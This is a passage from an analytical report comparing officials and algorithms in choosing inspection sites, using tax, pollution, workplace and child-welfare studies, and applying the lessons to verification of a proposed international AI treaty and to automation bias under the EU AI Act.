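### Working without the software again

The errors participants made after the AI was turned off also raise the concern that using a tool may change how people work without it. An analyst whose skill has declined will be less able to notice what the software misses.

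Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline among 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the video during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent after.

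A drop of this size would matter to patients, but the study cannot show that the software caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The number of examinations in the study also nearly doubled after the software arrived, and busier doctors may find fewer growths. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when no marks appeared. That might be easier to reverse.

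Vicente and Matute did assign people at random, but their participants had learned the AI's particular mistake within 60 pictures and had no long-practised skill to lose. A verification body could run a better test by giving a tool to randomly chosen analysts first, then later having all the analysts read the same unfamiliar images without it.

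## Tax, pollution and workplace inspections: who chooses the site

A screening clinic can have someone read every mammogram, but an inspectorate can visit only some of its sites. An official, a rule or a program has to choose which. Tax offices, a pollution board and a workplace-safety agency have let researchers compare these methods by the tax evasion found, the pollution cut or the injuries prevented.

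The results are mixed. Officials did better than random selection in India and better than an algorithm in Senegal, but studies of Italian tax audits and American workplace inspections estimate that statistical targeting would have achieved much more than the agencies' own methods.

### Why an override is hard to judge

Suppose software recommends 50 sites, and an official drops 20 of them and adds 20 others. Inspectors then find violations at 15 of the 30 recommended sites they visit, and at 8 of the 20 sites the official added. The overrides look like a mistake, since the official's own picks did worse (40 percent against 50). But the added sites replaced the 20 that the official dropped, and nobody visited those. What matters is:

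Value of overrides = violations found at added sites − violations inspectors would have found at dropped sites

The overrides produced a net gain of six detected violations if the dropped sites had two violations, and a net loss of four if they had twelve. The inspection records would be the same in either case.

The official may have had a good reason for the change that is not in the data, such as a tip from a former employee. But *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a theoretical paper on how service organisations route their customers, points out that when a person notices something software cannot, often nobody else can check it. An official who is allowed to act on a hunch could therefore also make a change to spare a friend or avoid a difficult trip.

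Software that learns from past inspections has the same gap in its data. If officials visited small workshops only after a complaint, it may send inspectors to ones that nobody has complained about.

Random choice is the most direct solution. An agency that visits a random sample of the dropped sites can estimate what the rest contain. In some years, Pakistan went much further and chose all its income-tax audits at random. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used data from those years to estimate how much an audit recovers immediately, how it changes the tax paid later, and what it costs. They could then test their targeting rules on data they had held back, without depending on which taxpayers an official had found suspicious.

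Where there is no lottery, differences between officials can help estimate how many violations there are at sites an official doesn't visit. Suppose an agency assigns sites in rotation, giving two officials 100 similar sites each. The first visits 20 and finds 10 violations, while the second visits 40 and finds 14. If both rank sites in much the same order, the second official's extra 20 visits found four violations, so about one in five of the next 20 sites on the first official's list would have had one. The method fails if the two officials look for different things, and it can't be used to estimate violations at the 60 sites that neither would visit.

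### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

The pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat has too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the regulations require, so its officials decide where to go. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to find out whether letting officials choose helps.

The trial covered 960 heavily polluting plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a page on the trial by the research centre J-PAL. The researchers randomly put 481 plants in a treatment group and the other 479 in a comparison group. Each treatment plant was due an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. Officials had no say in which treatment plants received the extra visits.

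The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but the plants' compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors also found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits officials chose.

This trial changed both the number of inspections and how they were chosen. To separate the effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the board receives an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. The board concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. In the model's simulations, inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random.

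That is strong evidence that the officials knew something useful, but even officials with only a vague idea of which plants are dirty can easily do better than a lottery. Duflo and colleagues also found that the board's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An algorithm with readings from sensors in the chimneys might do better than the officials. The threefold figure also comes from a model that assumes the board is trying to reduce pollution, so it is weak evidence about whether any official had other motives.

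### Tax audits in Senegal

A trial in Senegal directly compared officials with an algorithm. Tax inspectors there used to choose all the firms they audited. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) wrote in their trial registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, that inspectors' private information could be valuable, but that relying on it "opens the door to discrimination".

From 2018, inspectors chose about half of the audit programme in the participating tax offices, and a risk score chose most of the rest. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, an early account of the trial, explain how the score worked. It used two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy was a conflict between a firm's tax return and someone else's records, for example when customs data implied more sales than the firm had declared. An anomaly was an odd figure compared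 with similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin. In its final form, the score combined four discrepancies and six anomalies over four years:

Risk score = sum over years and warning signs of (year weight × sign weight × size of irregularity)

The researchers chose the weights by judgment. They gave discrepancies more weight than signs such as an odd profit margin, which might mean only that a firm was badly run. They chose this approach over machine learning because they wanted inspectors to understand why a firm was selected, and because there were few digital records of past audits to train a model on. An early machine-learning version predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators.

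*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that audits chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, and detected 47 percent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have increased the evasion detected only moderately.

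The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The 2022 account, based on partial results, found no significant difference in the payments that inspectors demanded. In another version of the later paper's abstract, listed in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues), the algorithm's audits detected 89 percent less evasion. The 47 percent figure is the better one to use because it also appears in the files for checking the final results, which Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues published in January 2026 as *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. It should still be treated with some caution because the estimate has changed so much between versions.

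The design put the algorithm at a slight disadvantage because inspectors chose first. If the algorithm picked a firm they had already chosen, it had to take the firm with its next highest score instead. It therefore got no credit for good targets that both methods selected, though there were very few of these.

### What happened to the audits nobody carried out

A spreadsheet labelled the cases inspectors had not chosen as "New methods", so inspectors knew which ones they were. The head of the tax authority signed an instruction to take the cases in a set order that mixed both kinds, but the researchers could not make inspectors follow it.

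Inspectors' preference for auditing large firms explained some of their reluctance to start the algorithm's cases. The firms they picked declared sales 53 percent higher on average than those the algorithm picked. But in the 2022 analysis, inspectors were less likely to start the algorithm's cases at almost every size of firm.

This makes the 47 percent hard to interpret, because an algorithm can find less evasion either by choosing worse targets or by choosing targets that nobody pursues. Suppose inspectors carried out 70 percent of their own cases and 53 percent of the algorithm's (the figures are invented, but the gap between them is right), and that a skipped case counts as finding nothing. Both problems would then contribute to the shortfall. Skipping alone would reduce the evasion detected by 24 percent, and the completed audits would have to find about 30 percent less each to explain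 the rest.

Inspectors may have had good reasons to skip some cases, such as knowing that a firm had closed its main business. But nobody audited the skipped firms, so the results cannot distinguish good judgment from unwillingness to audit firms that someone else had chosen.

A small share of the desk audits, which a single inspector does from the office, were drawn at random and carried the same "New methods" label as the algorithm's cases. Inspectors therefore could not have been rejecting the algorithm in particular, at least for desk audits. They may have been rejecting any case that came from outside, so the evidence does not establish algorithm aversion.

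The researchers also gave inspectors extra help with a random selection of desk audits. For some firms, inspectors received the combined data in a readable form, and for others, a list of the three main warning signs. According to the 2022 account, the help made inspectors more likely to start an audit but no better at finding evasion. If that result holds up, making the work easier can increase the number of audits without correcting a poor choice of target.

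### Where algorithms did better

The same tax administration got very different results with property. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied how it valued buildings for tax during the first digital property census in Dakar, the capital. They varied how far each valuation relied on officials or on an algorithm, and compared the results with professional assessors' valuations, according to TaxProf Blog's *IFS Working Paper*. In a summary for the World Bank, Knebelmann reports that the algorithm made the tax fairer because officials undervalued the wealth of the richest. Officials did worse because they knew too little about property values, not because they colluded with owners.

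Software can value a building more easily than it can find a tax evader. The owner cannot easily hide the building, and an assessor can estimate its value, but a firm deliberately keeps evasion out of the records that the algorithm reads. The two Senegalese results are therefore compatible, and verification is closer to finding evaders than to valuing buildings.

Richer data may also help with tax evasion. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the tax returns of all sole traders in Italy and the results of past audits. They developed a method that accounts for how officials had chosen those audits. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10 percent of audits with audits chosen by their algorithm would increase the evasion detected by as much as 38 percent.

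This conflicts with the Senegalese trial less than it first seems to. In Senegal, inspectors filled only half of the programme, so they could use their best leads, and the algorithm's choices were compared with those. The Italian estimate compares the algorithm with officials' weakest choices. An inspectorate could judge its top ten targets very well and have little idea whom to visit after that. But the Italian figure is a prediction from records, and it could be too high if auditors put less work into cases they had not chosen.

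The American workplace study also relies on predictions, but it starts with a programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with high injury rates and chose at random which to inspect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) compared the workplaces chosen with those that were not. They found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent.

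They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries other ways of choosing workplaces would have prevented. Choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries would have prevented more than twice as many as the actual inspections did. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well.

The second rule works almost as well as the first because of a simple relationship:

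Injuries prevented = expected injuries × share that an inspection prevents

If an inspection reduces injuries by about the same share everywhere, both rules produce the same list. That list can still differ greatly from a ranking by injury rate. A firm with 50 workers and 10 injuries per 100 workers a year has five injuries a year, while a firm with 1,000 workers and half that rate has 50. A 9 percent reduction prevents less than half an injury a year at the first firm and four or five at the second.

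A rule had produced the list and a lottery had picked from it, so the study did not test any official's judgment. It is better evidence for choosing the right thing to predict than for replacing people. The study also had an advantage that most verification bodies lack, because workplaces record their injuries whether or not they are inspected.

### Child-welfare scores that were wrong

These studies compare one way of choosing sites with another, but many inspectorates would give officials a machine's ranking and let them override it. The best field evidence on whether people override the recommendations they should comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

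Screeners there answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. In 2016 the county gave them a program that used official records about the family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. Screeners had to open an investigation for the highest scores unless a supervisor approved an exception. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the program some wrong data, so screeners had been seeing scores that were too high or too low.

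De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. They found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed approval.

If a screener rejects a call, nobody investigates, and it may never become clear whether the child was in danger. The fault let the researchers study screeners' decisions without knowing these outcomes. By comparing the score on the screen with the corrected one, they could tell that the decisions depended on more than the score screeners saw.

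Screeners could check the score against other evidence. They heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account, and they could look at the family's records themselves. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had only the image to check suggestions against, and wrong suggestions often misled them. People seem better at rejecting a wrong recommendation when they have separate evidence about the case than when they can only look again at the same material.

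The study does not show that the overrides protected more children, because the corrected score was only an estimate of risk and an override that agreed with it could still be wrong. But the result makes it less certain that officials will always follow a ranking if they have to justify departing from it.

### Why the results differ

| Choice studied | Compared with | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
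| Pollution inspectors, Gujarat | A lottery | Officials' visits cut pollution three times as much | Field trial and model |
| Risk score for tax audits, Senegal | Inspectors' choices | 47 percent less evasion detected | Field trial |
| Machine learning for tax audits, Italy | Officials' least promising 10 percent | Up to 38 percent more evasion detected | Prediction from records |
| Machine learning for workplaces, United States | List by injury rate, then a lottery | More than twice as many injuries prevented | Prediction based on a lottery |

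Differences in data explain much of the pattern. In Senegal, third-party records covered only about 28 percent of taxpayers. The preliminary results suggest that the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with such records, and less likely at firms without them. The final paper also attributes the algorithm's poor performance partly to limited data. The American agency, by contrast, had years of injury figures.

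Officials did well where data was scarce because they had private information. Senegal's inspectors specialise by industry or district, so they may know which firms report little income despite having a busy warehouse. But this knowledge also has limits, since Dakar's officials were worse than an algorithm at valuing buildings in their own city.

The usual argument for taking choices away from officials is that it reduces corruption, and these trials support that argument less than one might expect. The Senegalese algorithm did not reduce corruption, perhaps because it chose only the firm, while an inspector still carried out the audit and decided what to demand. If bribery happens during the audit, changing how firms are chosen can do little to prevent it. Kang and Silveira, in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, face the same question in California, where regulators can punish similar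 water-pollution violations differently. It is impossible to tell from uneven penalties alone whether they reflect expertise or private interests.

Effort is harder to assess. An inspector who starts an unwanted case can still do it badly, and the audit will then seem to confirm that the case was a poor choice. Brockmeyer reports in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* that algorithm-selected audits were faster, perhaps because the firms were smaller and simpler, or because inspectors gave up sooner. A better trial would hide from inspectors how each firm was chosen, perhaps by giving them the same kind of briefing for every case.

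The amount found is also only one way to judge a selection method. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation (2022)* tested ways of choosing tax audits for the US Internal Revenue Service, which already uses a small random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Two of the methods recovered similar amounts of money, but one audited people with higher incomes. An inspectorate with a choice like this cannot use the results to decide who should bear the inspections, a question that member states also dispute at the IAEA.

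### Inspecting a government

These explanations do not all apply equally well to inspections between states, but the problem of poor data applies fully and may be worse. A tax office can check a firm's return against customs records because the firm does not run the customs service. A government runs its own, so a verification body needs records the government does not control, such as other countries' export data and satellite images. Comparing a state's declaration with those records is the same idea as the Senegalese discrepancy. Anomalies are less useful between states because they depend on having many similar cases. A tax office can compare a restaurant with hundreds of others, but only a handful of countries have plants that enrich uranium.

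Officials probably have less private knowledge in international verification than in domestic inspection. A Senegalese inspector may work in the same city as the firms for years, while an international inspector visits for a few days under escort. Someone at headquarters who has followed one country for a decade may still notice that its explanation for a building has changed. The success of officials in Gujarat and Senegal is a reason to keep a way for such people to propose sites, but it does not show how often they would be right.

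When the inspected party is a government, bribery matters less than political pressure. A state can delay visas, complain about an official or threaten to withhold money. A fixed rule for choosing sites could protect staff from this pressure, because no individual would have chosen the site. None of the four main studies tested this benefit, but it could be the best argument for a rule, even if the rule finds slightly fewer violations.

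In international verification, an official unwilling to act on another's choice can leave a flagged site off the list of proposals, or a team can hurry through its visit. Inspectors cannot easily skip a visit that headquarters has arranged. A verification body could detect such reluctance by recording who or what proposed each site, whether a visit followed and how many hours it took. The Senegalese trial would have been misleading without a record of the audits that never happened.

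International bodies make too few visits to compare two methods of choosing sites within a useful time, and better records cannot solve this. The Senegalese audit programme, by contrast, included 1,298 firms for 2019 alone, and many of them had something for auditors to find. Suppose an international body finds a violation on 5 percent of the visits chosen by one method and 2.5 percent of those chosen by another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, it would need about 900 visits by each method. At 30 visits a year for each, this would take 30 years, and the software, the staff and the states' methods of concealment would all have changed by then.

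Concealment also weakens the comparison with domestic inspectorates. The 2022 account of the Senegalese trial assumes that firms do not change their behaviour while the two methods of finding evaders are compared. That is reasonable for a year or two, since most firms would not know how the new score worked. A government with a hidden site would try to learn what attracts inspectors, and it could also work out from past visits which places they ignore. Gujarat's board inspected half of its plants less than once a year, and a state that could identify its own rarely visited sites would know where to hide something.

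A body that makes few inspection visits can still test how well it chooses by using decisions it makes more often, such as which sites to photograph or which declarations to check against trade records. It could pick some of these sites and declarations at random without the diplomatic strain of sending inspectors to a site nobody suspects. The results would show whether officials or software are better at finding discrepancies, although discrepancies are much more common than violations and may have innocent causes.

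## An AI agreement: who decides which data centre to inspect

Inspectors enforcing an agreement to limit AI development would face the same problems of few visits, poor data and a government as the inspected party. As of November 2026, no agreement in force lets foreign inspectors into AI data centres. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine other countries have signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including against theft and smuggling. The United States and China have also discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it is not yet operating. Neither arrangement provides for inspections of data centres, so the choice of sites can only be studied through proposals.

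### What a tool could find

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs, from satellite images to customs records. They expect machine learning to help classify images and heat readings taken from above. They also describe ways to evade detection, such as building underground or pumping waste heat into a large body of water. They leave the question of how an international body should make its core decisions for later research.

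In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for these chips is narrow, so inspectors could record chips at the factory and follow them to their destination. If some went missing, the inspectors would know that they had overlooked something, but not where to look for it.

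The most detailed proposal is the full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. States would also have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. The table shows how useful Scher and colleagues expect three methods to be for checking on another country, based on their judgment rather than on tests.

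| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the training limit | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No use listed | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | No use listed | No use listed | Very useful |

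Software that searches images would therefore work best on the sites that are hardest to hide anyway. A state that wanted to cheat could finish a banned training run in 12 days with 1,000 chips. Those chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, while a large aluminium smelter uses hundreds, so a cluster inside a smelter would hardly show in its power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. Under the break-even formula from the Sandia experiments, a tool could make analysts' results worse at such hidden sites.

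Supply-chain records should help more with small clusters, but they already have a large gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for 100 to 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips. A count of missing chips would therefore start with a huge margin of error.

### Who would order the visit

Under the draft treaty, a state can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. A technical division that collects information from all the members can also prompt one through its own analysis. An Executive Council then decides by consensus. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters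 of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The test-ban treaty falls between the two, requiring 30 of 51 votes to approve an inspection.

Once the Council calls for an inspection, the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, which is close to the 18 a year that the New START nuclear treaty provided for, according to Wasil and colleagues. Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure none has become a secret data centre. If those visits counted towards the limit, they could use up the whole quota in a country with more than 20 smelters.

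A false alarm could waste a visit and let inspectors see military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. The draft also allows states to take "protective actions", including military attacks as a last resort, when there is credible evidence of banned development. If a state refused an inspection prompted by a false alarm, its rivals might treat the refusal as further evidence against it.

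The body that chooses which sites to inspect could follow the software's ranking without exception, let inspectors override it in writing, take separate nominations from the software and from analysts, or treat the software's output as one piece of evidence among others.

### If the ranking is binding

A binding ranking is fast because staff could send inspectors to the highest-scoring sites without waiting for a debate. The draft gives a state five days to answer another state's concerns, which is a large part of the 12 days that a 1,000-chip cluster would need. A binding ranking would also protect staff from political pressure.

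If a tool scores sites for inspection, a state that learned what raises the score could build a site with a low one. Staff could not act on an engineer's tip if the tool had no way to take it into account. In Senegal's tax audits, an algorithm with limited records found less evasion than inspectors did, and a body looking for hidden data centres might have even fewer records.

If the inspectors found nothing, the state could reasonably ask why they had come. Staff could show the state the score and the underlying data, but nobody would have judged whether the evidence about that building justified a visit. The people who approved the ranking method would have to answer for the mistake, perhaps years after their decision. They would also be responsible for a missed site, although they could say they had never considered it individually. The body would need to make a named official responsible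 for the tool's error rates from the start. The Council would also have to give up its right to approve each inspection, which neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept.

### If overrides need written reasons

If inspectors could override the software's ranking, they could use knowledge the software lacks. Written reasons for each override would let reviewers check the decision. To be useful, the reasons would have to name the site the inspector dropped as well as the one added, because the value of an override depends on both.

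The weakness of this rule is that agreeing with the tool takes no effort. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that people who must justify every departure from a system's advice become less willing to depart from it, even with good reason. They cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred using risk-assessment tools, which many of them did not consider very reliable, because the tools reduced the professional risk of a decision. They also describe doctors who fear for their reputations or licences if they prescribe more than a monitoring system recommends.

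An inspector would face a similar choice. She can blame the tool if she follows its ranking to an empty warehouse, but she is responsible for the mistake if she overrides the ranking and the site she dropped turns out to be in violation. The body could reduce this imbalance by asking for a short statement of the evidence for every site on the final list, whether or not the tool proposed it.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a later experiment by Skitka's group in which participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Being accountable for a different part of the task did not help. This suggests that the body should judge inspectors on their whole list instead of on each override. But 20 inspections a year would find too few violations to judge inspectors fairly on the results of the visits alone.

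### If tool and analysts nominate separately

The body could instead fill some of the inspection slots from the tool's ranking and the rest from analysts' nominations. Analysts would submit their nominations before seeing the ranking, as in an independent first reading. A site that the software failed to recognise could still reach the list, and an analyst would not have to argue against a score to nominate it. The draft treaty already has a similar arrangement, since an inspection can begin with either a state's request or the technical division's analysis.

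Separate nominations can also help estimate what both sides miss, if the body applies the same method to discrepancies that it can check from a desk. Suppose the tool finds 60 confirmed discrepancies in states' declarations and the analysts find 40, with 24 appearing on both lists. The analysts have found 40 percent of the tool's discrepancies. If they find the same share of all discrepancies, the total is:

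Estimated total = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists contain 76 different discrepancies, so about 24 remain unfound. This estimate is reliable only if a discrepancy that is hard for the tool to find is no harder than average for the analysts. A good disguise might fool both, making the estimate too low.

The main difficulty is deciding how many inspections to allot to analysts and how many to the machine, because there would be little evidence to base the split on. Analysts might also use their share on places that everyone already suspects, which would be safe but add little. Since everyone would know which visits a person had proposed, the inspected states could accuse the analysts of political bias.

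Responsibility for a wrongful inspection would fairly clearly lie with the analyst who signed the nomination or the official in charge of the tool. But nobody would be responsible for a site that neither the analysts nor the tool nominated, unless the body also appointed someone to look for sites missing from both lists.

### If the tool only informs

Under the last rule, officials decide, and they treat the tool's output as one piece of evidence. This rule is closest to the IAEA's workshop report, which states that AI cannot recommend safeguards conclusions. Officials can take account of the tool's known weaknesses, and a state that objects to an inspection can get an explanation from a person who considered the evidence.

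In practice, officials with hundreds of sites to consider might start at the top of the ranking and stop when they had filled the quota. The ranking would then in effect decide which sites were inspected, without the testing that a body would probably demand before formally making it binding. Officials who distrusted the tool could also ignore it, and nobody would know unless they recorded how they had used it.

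The official or council that ordered a wrongful inspection would clearly be responsible for it. Responsibility for a missed site is harder to assign. If the site was 300th on the list and nobody opened its file, nobody decided against inspecting it. The body could at least record which sites officials examined, so that a later inquiry could tell whether they had misjudged a site or never considered it.

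Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each receive all the technical body's information and run their own verification efforts, and each might use its own ranking software. If the rankings differed, neither government could easily check the other's ranking without seeing software that the other would probably want to keep secret.

### Is it wrong to defer to a good tool?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that accuracy is not the only consideration, which counts against choosing among these rules purely by which one finds the most violations. They distinguish two kinds of automation bias. People show the weak kind when they follow a machine without checking contrary evidence within their reach, which Jovchevski and colleagues consider a form of negligence. The strong kind is a form of deference, in which people have looked at such evidence and follow the machine anyway.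 They think this violates a duty to exercise judgment.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people should be involved in decisions with grave consequences because respect for those affected requires somebody to consider whether the action is justified in the particular case. A person who says "the evidence pointed the other way, but the system is usually right" has given a reason to trust the system, not a reason to act against these people, and so has not done the job that human involvement was meant to ensure. Jovchevski and colleagues even consider an error made in this way more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous machine.

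They accept that deference can be reasonable when a system reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot check. The difficult cases are those where a person has a view but also has reason to think the machine is better. They discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. In 67 of these, the experts abandoned their own assessment in favour of the AI's. Their answer became worse in 38 of those cases and better in 29.

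Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 cases as strong automation bias. But the experts could not know beforehand which cases would turn out badly, and they may have reasoned the same way in all 67. A bad outcome is therefore weak evidence that someone failed in a duty.

Their example of a loan officer makes the case better. She thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, and knows that the software's data contains too few people like him, but rejects him anyway because the software is usually accurate. She ignored a specific reason to doubt the software in this case. An analyst would make the same mistake by dismissing a lakeside building with a new power line because of its low score, despite knowing that the tool was trained only on air-cooled data centres.

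The argument draws on the debate about autonomous weapons, but most inspections are far less serious than a decision to kill. It is weak when software only decides which of 10,000 images an analyst opens first, and much stronger when a body is about to accuse a government, particularly under a treaty that allows the use of force. Insisting on human judgment can also reduce accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people made the AI's confident answers less accurate, and a body that made the same kind of mistake might miss a site that threatens everyone.

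### Devices that make people reconsider

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two kinds of software intended to prevent unthinking deference. One, a reflection machine, displays questions about the advice, such as whether another explanation fits the evidence or whether the person has overlooked something in the context. For a flagged smelter, it might display a question about what else could explain the extra heat. Because it would not propose an answer, the analyst would have less to accept uncritically.

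A defeater gives the person a specific reason to doubt the advice. An undercutting defeater identifies a problem with the quality of the data, such as a heat reading that is two years old. A rebutting defeater provides evidence for a different conclusion, such as shipping records showing that the smelter has increased its aluminium output enough to explain the heat. Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters more suitable for countering automation bias.

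These examples all concern sites that the tool has flagged. To help with omission errors, the software would also have to present evidence against low scores, perhaps by showing an analyst that a supposedly disused factory has bought several large transformers. It could do this only if it had records that the ranking did not use or did not weigh properly. Checking every low-scoring site this way could produce a second long list of flags.

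Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters would overload people, who might then dismiss them automatically. Mandatory questions could also become a formality. They suggest varying the questions and responding to what people answer, but they offer no measurements from inspection work of how long the benefit would last. The devices also take time, although this matters less when choosing an inspection than when flying an aircraft.

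### Article 14 as a model

The European Union has already written human oversight of AI into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is a modest requirement. Participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment knew roughly how often the AI was wrong and still followed its mistakes. Article 14 does not set a maximum rate at which overseers may accept wrong advice, so a treaty that copied it would need to add a way of measuring that rate.

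The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These exceptions cover many of the situations where a wrong identification could do the most harm, so a treaty would have good reason to leave them out.

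These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Choosing sites for an international inspection is not among the listed uses, so Article 14 is only a model for an AI agreement.

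Requiring two people to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose each person accepts 20 percent of false flags and 90 percent of correct ones, and their errors are independent. Together they would accept 4 percent of the false flags and 81 percent of the correct ones. If both had first seen the same high confidence score, their errors would probably overlap, and the second person would add less protection than in this example.

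A verification body could require two people to confirm the evidence before it names a site to the state concerned, but allow either of them to keep the site under examination. This would protect states from hasty accusations without letting one sceptical analyst close a promising case. It would not help find sites the tool had failed to flag, because Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only when the system reports a match.

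### How to use 20 inspections

Suppose a state has 400 known sites that could hold a banned cluster, and four of them do. The inspection body can carry out 20 inspections a year, the limit in the draft treaty. It uses the tool's ranking to choose 14 sites, lets analysts choose four, and picks two at random. The success rates for the ranking and the analysts are invented.

| How the body chooses | Inspections a year | Chance that each finds a violation (%) | Violations found a year, on average |
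|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's ranking | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Analysts' nominations | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Random choice | 2 | 1 | 0.02 |

The random inspections would find one violation every 50 years on average. They would find violations that the tool had missed even less often, since some of the four sites would already be high on its ranking.

They therefore cannot measure what the tool misses. After ten years, the body would have made 20 random visits, with an 82 percent chance that none had found anything. That clean record would be reassuring, but it would be very weak evidence of compliance. Even if 50 of the 400 sites were in violation, 20 random visits would find nothing about 7 percent of the time, so a clean record could not rule out that many violations at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

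The analysts' nominations would also be hard to evaluate, since the analysts would find only one violation every five years. A body that cut their share after three years without finding one would be reacting to chance.

Random inspections would still have some value because a state could not be certain that any known site would escape inspection, although each site would have only a 0.5 percent chance of a random visit in a given year. Because some visits would be random, an inspection would also not necessarily imply an accusation. If the next two sites on the ranking each had a 4 percent chance of being in violation, inspecting two random sites instead would detect only 0.06 fewer violations a year on average. But a random draw can include only sites on the list, so it cannot find an unknown data centre.

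### Measuring misses with test images

Seeded test images can provide far more evidence, because the body can choose how many to use. If analysts catch half of 200 test images, the 95 percent margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.069

The true catch rate for images of that kind is therefore probably between 43 and 57 percent. If analysts read 20,000 images a year, the test images would make up 1 percent of their work, so targets would stay rare.

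The body would need to include both images the tool flags and images it does not. This would show how often analysts accept correct flags and how often they find targets the tool has not flagged, two of the quantities in the break-even formula. With 100 images of each kind, the margin of error for each rate would be about 10 percentage points. Results for individual analysts would be much less certain. If ten analysts shared the 200 images equally, each would see 20, and the margin would be about 22 points.

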